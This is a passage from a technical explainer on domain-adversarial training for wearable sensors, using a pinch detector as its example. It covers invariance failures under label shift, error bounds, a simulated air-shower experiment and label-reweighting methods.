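DANN improved all four results, but only from slightly below chance to slightly above it. M3BAT did better by using separate encoders for features that differ a lot between countries and features that differ little. Even so, a mood detector with an AUC of 0.58 would have little practical use. The low scores may be because the phone data was a weak predictor of mood even in the country where the network was trained, as the last column shows.

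Meegahapola and colleagues also transferred estimates of energy use from earbuds to a wristband and a headband. Seventeen people wore all the devices at once while they rested, cycled and ran. This setup suits an ordinary domain adversary because the devices recorded the same moments, so the labels have the same distribution in every domain. DANN reduced the error compared with no adaptation, but fine-tuning with labels from the new device reduced it further.

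### Why movement is a hard nuisance

For the pinch detector, the engineer would like the adversary to predict whether the wearer is sitting, walking or running. Well-controlled studies that train an adversary to do this, for either gestures or heart rate, are hard to find.

*Beyond Physical Labels* (2026) tests a loosely related case, recognising gestures from their effect on WiFi signals instead of from a worn sensor. In preliminary experiments, the adversary predicted physical conditions such as the person's orientation. The results suggested that such labels may help less than expected when conditions change, and may even do harm. The paper attributes the weak performance of earlier adversarial methods in this field to the coarseness of physical labels. The label "walking" could be too coarse as well, since it covers both strolling with a hand in a pocket and striding with both arms swinging.

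Researchers more often filter out movement or imitate it than use an adversary. Lyu and colleagues used an adversary for the change from phone to earbud, but handled head movements with a filter that removed everything faster than five cycles a second. With the filter, accuracy rose from 84% to 90% when the wearer tilted their head and from 85% to 93% when they turned it from side to side, but fell from 93% to 90% when the head was nearly still. *OpenWatch* overlays recorded walking signals on gestures, repeating or trimming each walking segment to fit. This produces labelled examples of "walking" gestures with little effort, but it cannot reproduce how people change a gesture to keep pace.

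Motion is harder to hide than the position of an electrode because removing it may also remove information the network needs. In activity recognition, motion largely determines the label. MHEALTH treats jogging and running as separate activities, for example, and speed is an obvious way to tell them apart. But people also move at different speeds, which Calatrava-Nicolás and colleagues name as one reason activity recognition fails on new users. An adversary that penalises speed because it identifies people also weakens a cue to the activity.

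Motion also indicates effort, which affects heart rate. A watch measures the pulse by shining light into the skin and recording how much comes back. *PPGnet* (2019) explains that movement disturbs this signal, often at frequencies that overlap with the pulse's. For example, a runner who takes 160 steps a minute and has a heart rate of 160 beats a minute produces two rhythms at the same frequency. Heart-rate methods therefore commonly use accelerometer readings as an additional input.

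Adversarial training also has difficulty when the label is closely tied to movement. Suppose a wearer's heart beats 60 to 90 times a minute when sitting and 130 to 170 times when running. The heart rate alone then shows whether the person is running, so features that completely hide running cannot predict the heart rate. Giving the adversary the label, heart rate, does not solve this, because conditional invariance compares examples with the same label and no heart rate here occurs in both states. The engineer would need recordings where the two overlap, for instance from the minutes after a run, when the wearer is sitting but the heart is still beating fast.

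Finally, movement reveals identity, and some earphones recognise their owner by gait. Using an adversary to hide the user may therefore remove part of the walking signal, and vice versa. If some participants supplied most of the walking data, it would be hard to tell whether an adversary had learned to detect users or walking.

### When identity is the label

A pinch detector treats the user's identity as a nuisance, but a device that must recognise its owner uses it as the label. In *AccLock*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) built such a device from an earbud whose accelerometer picks up the tiny head movements caused by each heartbeat. Their nuisance is everything in the signal that does not distinguish people, including the basic shape all heartbeats share.

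Each half of the encoder's output goes through its own network. The first branch learns to identify the person, and the system uses only this branch to recognise the owner. The second ends in another identity classifier behind a gradient reversal layer, so training removes identity from that branch's features. A decoder must reconstruct the heartbeat signal from both branches together. Any identity information it needs therefore has to come from the first branch, while the second can carry what people have in common. A further penalty discourages the two sets of features from pointing in the same direction.

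Wang and colleagues tested 33 people in three groups, always on a group that had supplied no training data. When wearers were still, the system accepted 3.13% of attempts by other people and rejected 2.99% of attempts by the owner. Movement raised both error rates:

| Condition | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Still | 3.13% | 2.99% |
| Shaking the head | 7.79% | 7.95% |
| Talking | 8.71% | 9.91% |
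| Walking | 13.86% | 14.10% |

Gradient reversal penalises identity in the branch that the system discards, but it does not penalise motion in the branch that the system keeps. The system relies on filters to remove motion, and walking produces more than they can remove. When the registration data also included ten short recordings of each owner talking, the errors during speech fell to 7.21% and 8.72%.

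It is also unclear how much the reversal helps when the wearer is still, because Wang and colleagues did not remove it on its own. They removed the reconstruction, the penalty on similar directions, both together, and the whole two-branch network, and the errors rose each time.

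## Why can perfectly invariant features raise the error?

Perfectly invariant features can raise the error even if people pinch equally often while sitting and walking, because the encoder may match seated pinches with walking windows that contain no pinch. If the pinch rates differ, every perfectly invariant encoder must make some false matches like these.

### An alignment that swaps the labels

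Zhao and colleagues built an example small enough to check by hand. For the watch, suppose each window is a single number x, spread evenly between −1 and 0 for seated users and between 1 and 2 for walking users. Seated windows contain a pinch if x is above −0.5, and walking windows contain one if x is below 1.5. Half the windows in each domain contain a pinch, and the rule "pinch if x is between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every window correctly.

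An adversary can easily distinguish these domains, so training would push the encoder to bring them together. One encoder that does this slides both groups into the same range:

```
z = x + 1   if x ≤ 0   (sitting)
z = x − 1   if x > 0   (walking)
```

The feature z is now spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both domains, so even an ideal adversary can only guess the domain. But seated pinches occupy the upper half of the range and walking pinches the lower half. Any label a predictor gives to a value of z is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other. Its source and target errors add up to 100%, so a detector with a 10% error on seated users has a 90% error on walking ones. This resembles the earlier example with reversed signs, but here the encoder caused the reversal.

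The Ben-David bound still holds. The table is for a detector that makes no errors on seated users and reports a pinch whenever its input lies in some interval.

| | Source error | Divergence term | J | Bound | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using x | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 50% |
| Using z | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

With x, the seated data fix one end of the interval at −0.5 but leave the other end free, so the error on walking users depends on where training puts that second end. With z, the divergence disappears, but J, the lowest joint error any single predictor can reach, rises by the same amount, and the training losses reflect only the drop in divergence.

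Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) prove in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that an encoder can lower the divergence but never J. An encoder followed by a predictor that uses its features is itself a predictor that uses the inputs. Fixing the encoder therefore leaves fewer predictors to choose from, and the best of them cannot beat the best of the original set.

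### Good and bad encoders with the same training loss

With a different encoder, which maps each walking window to 2 − x instead of x − 1, walking pinches also land in the upper half, and one rule classifies every window correctly. Both encoders allow zero source error and make the domains indistinguishable, so the training objective does not favor the second.

Johansson and colleagues make the same point with an encoder that only chooses one of two measurements. Suppose these are wrist tilt and the sharpness of the jolt, and that a sharp jolt always means a pinch. Seated users tilt the wrist down when they pinch and up otherwise, while walking users do the opposite. Each measurement on its own has the same distribution in both domains and predicts the seated labels perfectly. On walking windows, a detector based on sharpness is still always right, but one based on tilt is always wrong.

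This example satisfies covariate shift, and there are perfectly invariant features that predict the label in both domains. But no algorithm could choose the correct rule from labelled seated data and unlabelled walking data alone. The combinations of tilt and sharpness that occur in one domain never occur in the other, so the data fit both rules equally well. An engineer could choose by using knowledge from outside the data, such as the fact that pinches cause jolts.

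Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, believed that this problem affected every domain-adversarial method published until then. They called guaranteeing the right alignment an open problem. Their own guarantee adds assumptions about how much the encoder can stretch distances and how examples with the same label cluster.

### When the encoder merges different windows

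An encoder is invertible if its features determine the input. A non-invertible encoder gives some different inputs the same features. Covariate shift may then no longer hold for the features, as happened with the earlier encoder that gave every window the same features. This is because the probability of a pinch given the features now depends on how common each kind of merged window is in each domain.

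Suppose spikes come in two shapes. Whether the user is sitting or walking, 90% of short spikes and 10% of long ones are pinches. Among seated users, 80% of spikes are short, compared with 20% among walking users. A detector that uses the shape misclassifies 10% of spikes in both domains. But the shape also helps to identify the domain, so with a large enough adversarial weight the encoder learns to record only that a spike occurred. Overall, 74% of seated spikes and 26% of walking spikes are pinches. The detector learns to treat every spike as a pinch, which is wrong for 26% of seated spikes and 74% of walking spikes.

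Johansson and colleagues call the resulting extra error the excess target information loss. It is the detector's actual target error minus the error it would have if the features meant the same as in the source domain, or 74% − 26% = 48% here. They include it in a bound of their own:

```
target error ≤ reweighted source error + support gap + information loss
```

The reweighted source error counts each source mistake in proportion to how much more common its features are in the target domain. The support gap covers features that are rare or absent in the source domain. In the spike example, the three terms are 26%, 0 and 48%, and they add up to the actual error. An engineer can estimate the first two terms from the available data, but estimating the third requires labels from the target domain.

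### When the domains barely overlap

The support gap adds up how much more common features are in the target domain than in the source domain, counting only features whose source density is below a chosen threshold. If 60% of walking windows have features that no seated window has, the gap is 60%. The seated data do not limit the error on those windows, so the detector might label them all correctly or all wrongly.

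An encoder can close this gap only by giving walking windows the same features as some seated ones. It must discard information to do this, because an invertible encoder cannot make separate domains overlap, and discarding information risks merging windows that have different labels. Johansson and colleagues conjecture that training the encoder to allow reconstruction of the input might limit the information loss.

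Adversarial training also penalizes differences in proportion between domains that overlap. Suppose the seated recordings include every kind of window that occurs during walking, but in different proportions. The support gap is then zero if the threshold is low enough, and ordinary training with enough data could work well in both domains. The adversary can still use the difference in proportions to distinguish the domains, so training continues to change the features.

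Johansson and colleagues compared their measure, the support gap, with the maximum mean discrepancy, a common measure of the distance between two distributions, on two artificial problems. The source data covered the whole target domain in the first problem but only part of it in the second. The support gap was correctly larger for the second problem, which is harder (0.33, compared with 0 for the first), but the maximum mean discrepancy was smaller.

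### A lower bound when label rates differ

In the label-shift example, half of the seated windows contain a pinch but only a tenth of the walking windows do. Zhao and colleagues prove that invariant features then force a minimum joint error. Their proof uses the Jensen–Shannon distance d, the square root of the divergence measured in bits. Y denotes the true labels, Ŷ the predicted labels, Z the features, and S and T the two domains.

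```
1.  d(Y_S, Y_T) ≤ d(Y_S, Ŷ_S) + d(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) + d(Ŷ_T, Y_T)
2.  d(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) ≤ d(Z_S, Z_T)
3.  d(Y, Ŷ) ≤ √error                          (in each domain)
4.  √(source error) + √(target error) ≥ d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T)
5.  source error + target error ≥ ½ · [d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T)]²
```

Line 1 is the triangle inequality. Line 2 holds because the detector computes its predictions from the features, and no computation can make two distributions easier to distinguish. Line 3 holds because a detector that is rarely wrong must report pinches at nearly the true rate. Line 4 combines the first three. Line 5 uses √a + √b ≤ √(2(a + b)) and requires the label distributions to be at least as far apart as the feature distributions.

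With pinch rates of 50% and 10%, the divergence between the label distributions is 0.147 bits. If the features are exactly invariant, the joint error is at least half of that, or about 0.07. This bound also holds when each domain has its own encoder, as in ADDA, because the proof does not require a shared encoder.

The minimum of 40% given earlier for CDAN is much higher, and it follows from a simpler argument. With invariant features, the detector reports pinches at one rate r in both domains, and its error in each is at least the difference between r and the true rate, so

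```
source error + target error ≥ |r − 0.5| + |r − 0.1| ≥ 0.4
```

Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove this version in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, where the domains are groups of people and the aim is to treat the groups alike. A detector could reach the minimum of 0.4 by labeling every seated window correctly and finding every pinch in the walking windows, while falsely reporting a pinch in another 40% of the walking windows.

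The hypothetical spike detector is wrong 10% of the time in each domain under label shift, so its joint error is 20%. Exact invariance would raise the joint error to at least 40%. If the error on seated users stayed at 10%, the error on walking users would rise from 10% to at least 30%.

### Why the published bound is so loose

The published bound is more than five times lower than the simple one because of two steps in the proof. Line 3 uses the fact that the Jensen–Shannon divergence is no larger than the difference in rates, but for rates of 50% and 10% the divergence is only 0.147, while the difference is 0.4. Line 5 weakens the bound further unless the errors in the two domains are equal. If the source error were zero, it would halve the minimum target error from the 0.147 implied by line 4 to 0.073.

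Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not the tightest possible. In their example with swapped labels, half the windows in each domain contain a pinch, so the bound is 0 although the joint error is 1. The simple argument also gives a bound of 0, because both bounds reflect only errors that result from different label rates.

For features that are only partly invariant, Zhao and Gordon subtract the largest difference between the two domains in the probability of any set of feature values. When the only feature is whether a window has a spike, this difference is 32%, so the joint error must be at least 40% − 32% = 8%. The published lower bound is 0.4%.

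### How invariance distorts the features

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, use a more general form of the earlier equation for the gap between domains, which also gives the size of the distortion. For the spike feature it reads

```
overall gap = 0.1 · (gap among pinches) + 0.9 · (gap among other windows)
              + (0.1 − 0.5) · (0.9 − 0.1)
```

Each gap is the share of walking windows with the feature minus the share of seated ones. Under label shift, the two gaps on the right start at zero, which leaves the overall gap of −0.32 found earlier. To close the overall gap without changing how it represents pinches, the encoder must raise the gap among windows without a pinch to 0.32/0.9, or about 0.36. It does this by giving the "spike" feature to 46% of the walking windows without a pinch, instead of 10%. The error on walking users then rises from 10% to 42%.

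The last term is larger for a more useful feature, so a feature that better indicates a pinch must be distorted more. *The Pokémon Theorem* derives the best possible trade-off for partly invariant features, which gets worse as the difference in label rates grows. In *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, Luo and Ren (2024) extend the earlier conflict between marginal and conditional invariance to more than two labels. They show that the two kinds of invariance cannot both hold if no label's feature distribution is a weighted combination of the others'.

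Zhao and Gordon used US census data to measure how partial invariance affects error. The network predicted whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women, and the adversary predicted the person's sex. The table shows how much the network's rate of high-income predictions differed between men and women, and the sum of its error rates on the two groups.

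| Adversarial weight | Difference in predicted rates | Joint error |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 18.9 points | 27.5% |
| 0.1 | 19.0 points | 27.8% |
| 1 | 11.3 points | 28.6% |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 29.5% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 36.0% |

The joint error rose with every increase in the weight, as the theory suggests, but not in proportion to the invariance gained. Raising the weight to 5 removed most of the difference in predicted rates and added only 2 points to the joint error. Raising it to 50 added another 6.5 points but barely reduced the difference further. Much of the added error at the highest weight was therefore probably avoidable. The adversary may have disrupted training, for example.

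### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Zhao and colleagues looked for the same effect in DANN, using the MNIST, USPS and SVHN digit collections, in which the ten digits occur at different rates. In the four transfers they plotted, accuracy on the target digits rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell. Accuracy on the source training data kept improving, so an engineer with only source labels would not have seen the decline.

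To make the label rates differ more, they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and used all of USPS as the target domain. In another test, they kept only zeros and ones in both collections and removed 70% of the zeros from MNIST. If the digits were equally common beforehand, then by the simple argument the joint error would be at least 27% in both tests. The decline was stronger than in the original transfers and large compared with the variation between five runs.

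These results fit the theory but do not isolate the cause. The collections also differ in how the digits look, so the encoder could have matched the wrong digits for reasons unrelated to their frequency. Zhao and colleagues report no comparison with equal label rates.

An experiment by Johansson and colleagues separates the two causes better. They used ordinary MNIST images in both domains and removed all images of one digit after another from the target domain. The images did not otherwise differ between domains, so the adversary had nothing useful to remove, and a network trained only on the source data should have worked well. DANN became steadily less accurate as more digits were removed. When the target domain was MNIST-M, which has coloured backgrounds, DANN helped while few digits were missing, but as more were removed it eventually did no better than training on the source data alone.

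Johansson and colleagues then froze DANN's features and trained a new label predictor on them with target labels. The new predictor was almost as accurate as a network trained entirely on labelled target data. The features therefore still distinguished the target digits, and DANN's errors came mainly from a mismatch between those features and the rule learned on the source data. This failure resembles the example with swapped labels more than the one with merged spikes.

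### How likely are the bad alignments?

These proofs show that invariant features and a small source error do not guarantee a small target error, but not that the method usually does harm. DANN improved on ordinary training in all four of its main image transfers, with the largest gain from MNIST to MNIST-M. The label rates in that transfer are nearly the same, so the lower bound is close to zero. Johansson and colleagues take the good results on this transfer as evidence that suitable invariant features exist for it.

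One defense of the method is that a bad alignment may require a more unusual encoder than training is likely to find. *The Role of Embedding Complexity in Domain-invariant Representations* (Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka, 2019) supports this with an example. The inputs are points in a plane, the encoder reduces each point to one number, and the label rates differ slightly between the domains. The best linear encoder matches the labels correctly across domains but leaves a small difference between the feature distributions. A sufficiently flexible encoder can remove that difference, but it makes every target prediction wrong. The flexible encoder scores better on the training objective, so only a limit on the encoder prevents the failure. Chuang and colleagues call this overfitting the alignment.

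One suggestion is to use the simplest encoder that can still make the features match across domains. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, may also help because they preserve its spatial layout.

In *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020) trained DANN with encoders of different depths. As they added layers, target error first fell and then rose. With too many layers, it was 19.8% above its lowest value for MNIST to MNIST-M and 8.8% above it for SVHN to MNIST. Adding layers to the label predictor had much less effect on target error, and the encoder's depth had much less effect on source error. A well-chosen encoder can therefore avoid much of this increase in error, but source error gives little help in choosing one.

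Limiting how sharply the encoder can bend or stretch its input is not always enough either. In the example with swapped labels, the good and bad encoders both preserve distances exactly within each domain. Both can also be extended smoothly across the gap between the domains without increasing any distance, so a limit on stretching would allow both.

The defender's argument about realistic encoders also does not apply when label rates differ, because the minimum joint error of 0.4 holds for every encoder, simple or flexible, that makes the features exactly invariant. In practice, a moderate adversarial weight leaves the features only partly invariant, which lowers the minimum, as in the census data. But people probably pinch less often while walking, so an engineer working on the watch would need to correct for the difference in pinch rates, for instance by reweighting the seated windows,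 before pushing for full invariance.

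## What happens when nuisance and label shift together, and can reweighting repair it?

Correcting for different pinch rates is harder when walking also changes the signal, because the engineer must estimate the rates with a detector that walking has made unreliable. Kharuk studied this combination in a simulated physics experiment where each change can be switched on separately. The simulation also provides the true labels in both domains, which a real experiment would not.

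### A simulated detector

A high-energy particle from space that hits the atmosphere sets off a cascade of other particles, called an air shower. Kharuk's imaginary detector has nine stations on the ground, in a square grid with 1,500 metres between neighbours. Each station records a pulse as the shower arrives, and a network estimates the energy of the original particle from the nine pulses and the stations' positions. The label E is the logarithm of that energy, on a scale where 0 means 10^18 electronvolts and 1 means ten times as much. The total signal in a pulse depends on the energy and on the station's distance r from the centre line of the shower:

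```
signal = 100 · 10^E · (r / 800 m)^(−β)
```

The number β sets how steeply the signal falls with distance. The source domain, where β is 3, stands for a physicist's simulation, and the target domain stands for real data.

The label loss uses 40,000 source events with energies spread evenly over the whole range. The adversary compares 30,000 unlabelled target events with another 30,000 source events, whose energies follow the physicist's guess at the real energy spectrum (the distribution of energies among real showers). That guess may well be wrong, since the experiment is often meant to measure the spectrum.

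Kharuk scores each network by the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true spectra of the target events. A distance of 0.1 means that energies would have to move by a factor of about 1.26, on average, to turn one spectrum into the other. Because of noise, the distance is about 0.003 even when the two domains are identical. Each result is an average over five trainings.

### Switching the changes on

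| Difference between the domains | Distance without an adversary | Distance with an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse shape | 0.055 | 0.005 |
| Shower physics | 0.143 | 0.014 |
| Energy spectrum | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Shower physics and energy spectrum | 0.143 | 0.14 at best |

The pulse shape is a true nuisance because source pulses are bell curves and target pulses have a sharper peak, but the area under the pulse, which indicates the energy, is the same. An ordinary network learned to use details such as the pulse's height or width, and its average error was ten times as large on target events as on source events. The adversary could distinguish the domains only by shape, so adversarial training removed the network's reliance on shape. Any adversarial weight λ from 0.005 to 0.05 worked.

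The change in shower physics is a conditional shift. In the target domain β is 3 + 0.5E, so the signal of an energetic shower falls more steeply than the simulation assumes. Physicists have reason to worry about such errors, because simulated showers have long differed from real ones in their number of muons, one kind of particle in the cascade. The ordinary network underestimated energetic showers most. When the true label rose by 1, its prediction rose by only 0.49 on average, compared with 0.97 for the network trained with the adversary.

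Adaptation can succeed here because nine station readings are more than enough to determine two unknowns, the energy and the steepness. In the formula, the signal at 800 metres does not depend on β. A network that in effect fits a curve through the nine readings and takes its value at 800 metres would therefore be right for any steepness. The features of such a network can still reveal the domain, and Kharuk found that they did, but the prediction no longer depends on it.

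A single adversary also worked when both of these changes occurred together, reducing the distance to 0.009. Kharuk added a second adversary that received the features of one station's pulse at a time, but it did not help. When only this second adversary could influence the pulse features, the distance tripled. It was not given how far the station was from the shower, so it could not distinguish a steeper fall in the signal from a lower energy.

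With a pure label shift, the target labels average 0.286 and the physicist's guess averages 0.4, but a shower of a given energy looks the same in both domains. The ordinary network was already as accurate as the noise allowed. Adding the adversary at λ = 0.05 tripled the distance by moving the predictions slightly towards the guess. At λ = 0.15 and above, training collapsed, and even the error on source events grew about tenfold. Kharuk concludes that it is best not to adapt under pure label shift.

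### Why the label loss stops protecting the predictions

When the physics and the spectrum both differed, the ordinary network again had a distance of 0.143, since it never uses the guessed spectrum. The adversary brought almost no improvement at any λ, but it reversed the bias. Its predictions rose by 1.22 when the true label rose by 1, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary network, so the predicted spectrum was too wide instead of too narrow.

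The adversary's gradient pushes the encoder towards features that are robust to the steeper fall in the signal, which is useful, but also towards features that hide the difference in energies between source and target showers, which is harmful. Under pure label shift, the label loss limits the harm. Target showers look exactly like source showers of the same energy, so the encoder cannot distort predictions for target showers without also distorting them for source showers, which raises the label loss.

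A change in physics removes this protection. The encoder can distinguish target showers by their steeper fall and shift their predictions without changing the source predictions. The label loss therefore stays low, and nothing in the training objective counteracts the adversary.

The watch has the same weakness. Under label shift, an encoder can hide the difference in pinch rates by giving the "spike" feature to more of the walking windows without a pinch. If walking doesn't change the signal, the encoder would have to do the same to similar seated windows, which would raise the label loss. If arm swing marks the walking windows, the encoder can alter them alone. Real walking probably changes both the signal and the pinch rate, so the second case is more relevant.

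### Reweighting by predicted labels

If the source and target events had the same spectrum, energy would not help the adversary to identify the domain, and only the difference in physics would remain for it to use. Kharuk's remedy, adaptive domain adaptation or ADA, tries to create this situation by weighting the source events in the domain loss. The true target spectrum is unknown, so the network's predictions take its place. The range of energies is divided into ten bins:

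```
weight of every bin ← 1
for each epoch:
    train on the label loss and the domain loss,
        weighting the adversary's source events by bin
    p_source, p_target ← share of predicted energies in each bin
    ratio ← p_target / p_source, limited to between 0.01 and 30
    weight ← 0.3 · ratio + 0.7 · previous weight
```

Similar weighting already existed for classification, and ADA extends it to a continuous label. Averaging the new weights with the old ones makes them fluctuate less from epoch to epoch.

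The procedure is circular, because the weights depend on the predictions they are supposed to help correct. Once the weights settle, the weighted source events have the same predicted spectrum as the target events, whether or not the predictions are right. The adversary therefore cannot detect an error that shows only in the predicted spectrum. It can correct the predictions only through other differences between the source and target events, such as how the signal falls with distance.

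Kharuk varied the guessed spectrum and tried three versions of the change in physics. When the guess was correct, plain DANN had distances of 0.008 to 0.030, compared with about 0.05 for ADA, whose fluctuating weights only added noise. DANN did better only in a narrow range around the correct guess. When the guessed average was 0.3 too high, DANN's distances were about 0.09 to 0.29 and ADA's were 0.03 to 0.09.

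The effect of the circularity depends on the direction of the original bias. When the signal falls more steeply than the simulation assumes, the network underestimates energies, and a guess that is too high partly offsets this. With β = 3 + 0.5E, ADA's distance fell from 0.078 to 0.046 as the guess rose. When the signal falls less steeply, the network overestimates energies. The weights then emphasise high-energy source events, which reinforces the overestimate. With β = 3 − 0.2E, the distance grew from 0.05 to 0.09.

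ADA can do worse than no adaptation. When the pulse shape, physics and spectrum all differed and β = 3 − 0.2E, the ordinary network had a distance of 0.07, while ADA's rose to about 0.12 for the worst guess at the spectrum. Repeating the whole training, using the spectrum predicted in each round as the guess for the next, can help. A few rounds reduced the distance for a very poor starting guess from 0.113 to 0.045. But with β = 3 + 0.2E and a better starting guess, repetition raised the distance slightly, from 0.055 to 0.062.

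A different method was more accurate when only the pulse shape and the spectrum differed. Kharuk first trained the part of the encoder that processes single pulses, using an adversary but no energy labels, then froze it and trained the rest of the network. After one or two rounds of updating the guess, the distance was about 0.01, compared with 0.057 without adaptation. This method works only if the nuisance is confined to an early stage of processing. Arm swing probably isn't, because it mixes with the pinch in the same accelerometer readings.

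### Generalised label shift

Tachet des Combes and colleagues provide a theory of reweighting for classification. They assume generalised label shift, which means that some encoder makes the features conditionally invariant. Ordinary label shift requires the raw inputs to have this property, while the generalised version allows them to look quite different as long as suitable features exist. Let w_y be the rate of label y in the target domain divided by its rate in the source domain. Conditionally invariant features then satisfy

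```
P_T(z) = Σ_y w_y · P_S(z, y)
```

The adversary should therefore compare target features with weighted source features. In the label-shift example, the weight is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for a pinch and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for any other window. With these weights, 18% of the seated windows contain a spike, the same share as the walking windows, so a feature that detects spikes no longer helps the adversary.

The true pinch rate among walking users is unknown, but an engineer can estimate the weights from the errors that the detector makes on seated users. Of all the seated windows, 45% are pinches with a spike and 5% are other windows with a spike. The detector reports a pinch in 18% of the walking windows. If it makes the same kinds of error in both domains, then

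```
0.45 · w_pinch + 0.05 · w_other = 0.18
0.05 · w_pinch + 0.45 · w_other = 0.82
```

The solution is exactly 0.2 and 1.8. Dividing the predicted frequencies, as ADA does, would give 0.36 and 1.64 because it ignores the detector's errors. In matrix form the estimate is w = C⁻¹μ, where C holds the source frequencies and μ the predicted label rates in the target domain. Inverting a matrix estimated from limited data can be unstable, so Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead find the non-negative weights that come closest to solving the equations, and update them after every epoch.

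The estimate fails if walking also changes how spikes relate to pinches. When footsteps put spikes in 60% of the walking windows without a pinch, the detector reports a pinch in 75% of all walking windows. With 0.75 and 0.25 on the right-hand side, the equations give weights of 1.625 for pinch and 0.375 for no pinch, which imply that people pinch in 81% of walking windows when the true rate is 50%. An adversary that receives only the spike feature can't detect this error, because spikes now occur in 75% of both the weighted seated windows and the walking windows. Tachet des Combes and colleagues acknowledge that the weights can be stable without being correct.

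They also prove that matching the weighted features guarantees conditional invariance if each label occupies its own region of feature space and that region is the same in both domains. This condition rules out alignments that swap pinches with other windows, but checking it requires target labels.

The experiments made the label rates differ by discarding 70% of the source examples from half of the classes. The table gives accuracy in the target domain. The last column uses the true label rates, which would not be available in practice.

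| Images | No adaptation | DANN | Reweighted DANN, estimated weights | Reweighted DANN, true weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| Synthetic to real objects | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-Home | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

On Office-Home, the ordinary adversary helped very little without weights. Nearly all the benefit came from weighting the domain loss. On the digits, using the true weights in the domain loss alone gave 94.4% accuracy, compared with 84.5% when they were used in the label loss alone. In a further 100 transfers between MNIST and USPS digits, reweighted DANN beat plain DANN every time, by 6.6 points on average, and the gain tended to grow with the difference in label rates.

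These accuracies are the highest reached during training, and an engineer without target labels could not tell when that peak occurred. Reporting the peak probably favours plain DANN, whose accuracy on the digits declined after a few epochs while the reweighted version kept improving. The results are good evidence that weights help when label rates differ. They are weaker evidence that weights help with a sensor whose signal also changes meaning, because the experiments deliberately varied the label rates but not the kind of mismatch in the images.

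Luo and Ren argue that correcting for generalised label shift is necessary as well as sufficient for good predictions in both domains. Their proof is about what a successful correction achieves, so engineers still have to find the right features and weights.

### Invariance up to the point where it costs accuracy

Akuzawa and colleagues propose removing information about the domain only until removing more would reduce accuracy. They prove that if the input determines the label exactly, accurate features can leave at most H(D | Y) of uncertainty about the domain, which is the uncertainty that remains once the label is known. In the label-shift example, the label reveals 0.15 bits of the domain's 1 bit, so accurate features can leave at most 0.85 bits of uncertainty. DANN trains the features to leave the full bit, which reduces accuracy.

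The accuracy-constrained method described earlier needs several labelled domains and assumes that a new user will resemble the known users. It does not estimate how often the new user pinches.

The gains on real data were modest. For activity recognition on 16 new users in WISDM, accuracy was 84.0% without an adversary, 83.8% with an ordinary adversary and 84.4% with the constrained one, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.4 points. For emotion recognition from the voices of ten actors, the average accuracies were 62.4%, 60.3% and 64.0%, in the same order. Much of the drop with the ordinary adversary came from one actor, for whom accuracy fell from 76.6% to 47.2%. The constrained adversary reached 74.3% on that voice.

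Training with an ordinary adversary sometimes gave better accuracy than training with the constrained one at the best adversarial weight, but accuracy dropped sharply when the weight was too high. The constrained version was less sensitive to the weight, which is useful in practice because an engineer has no labelled data from the new user for tuning it.

### Learning what stays stable across several labelled domains

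Features that are conditionally invariant across twenty labelled users may well be invariant for a twenty-first. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components in Domain Adaptation*, build on this assumption. Their name for features that are invariant in both the known and the new domains is "conditionally invariant components". Their method has three steps:

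1. Use the labels of the known users to learn features that are conditionally invariant across them, and train a detector on those features.
2. Use this detector and the new user's unlabelled data to estimate the label weights, with the equations above.
3. Train again with these weights in the label loss, and keep the features conditionally invariant.

The first step avoids the swapped alignments among known users because it compares windows with the same true label. For the new user, the guarantee has three parts:

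```
target error ≤ weighted source error + error in the weights
               + deviation from conditional invariance
```

The deviation includes the new user, so the engineer cannot measure it without that user's labels. It is more likely to be small if the training users vary widely. Wu and colleagues show that, in a model where each domain shifts the average signal for each label, the number of training domains must grow at least in proportion to the number of independent directions in which the signal can shift. Training on twenty users who differ only in how hard they pinch would not prepare the detector for someone whose strap is loose.

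Repeating the three steps may not help, unlike the repeated training in the air-shower experiment. The reweighted detector is tuned to the new user's label rates, so it may be less accurate on the known users, and the next weight estimate would rely on those poorer predictions.

The method can also be too cautious, because it discards any feature that varies among the known users even if that feature would work for the new one. DANN could use such a feature, at the risk of a swapped alignment. Wu and colleagues therefore use the cautious detector to check the other. If label rates do not differ, they prove that

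```
target error of DANN ≥ source error of DANN
                       + disagreement in target − disagreement in source
                       − 2 · source error of the cautious detector
```

where disagreement is how often the two detectors give different answers. Suppose DANN is wrong on 2% of seated windows and the cautious detector on 5%, and that they disagree on 6% of seated windows and 60% of walking ones. DANN must then be wrong on at least 2% + 60% − 6% − 10% = 46% of the walking windows. The calculation needs no walking labels, but it relies on the cautious detector being truly invariant.

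The stable features can also prevent a swapped alignment during training. Wu and colleagues match the joint distribution of the new and stable features across domains. In the earlier choice between wrist tilt and the sharpness of the jolt, suppose data from many users have established that sharpness is stable. Sharp jolts come with a downward tilt in seated windows and an upward tilt in walking ones, so matching tilt and sharpness together would lead training to reject tilt.

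### Keeping only part of the relationship fixed

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, allow the relation between inputs and labels to change from one domain to another. They require only that it has the form

```
P(Y = y | x) = ρ_y(x, ψ(x))
```

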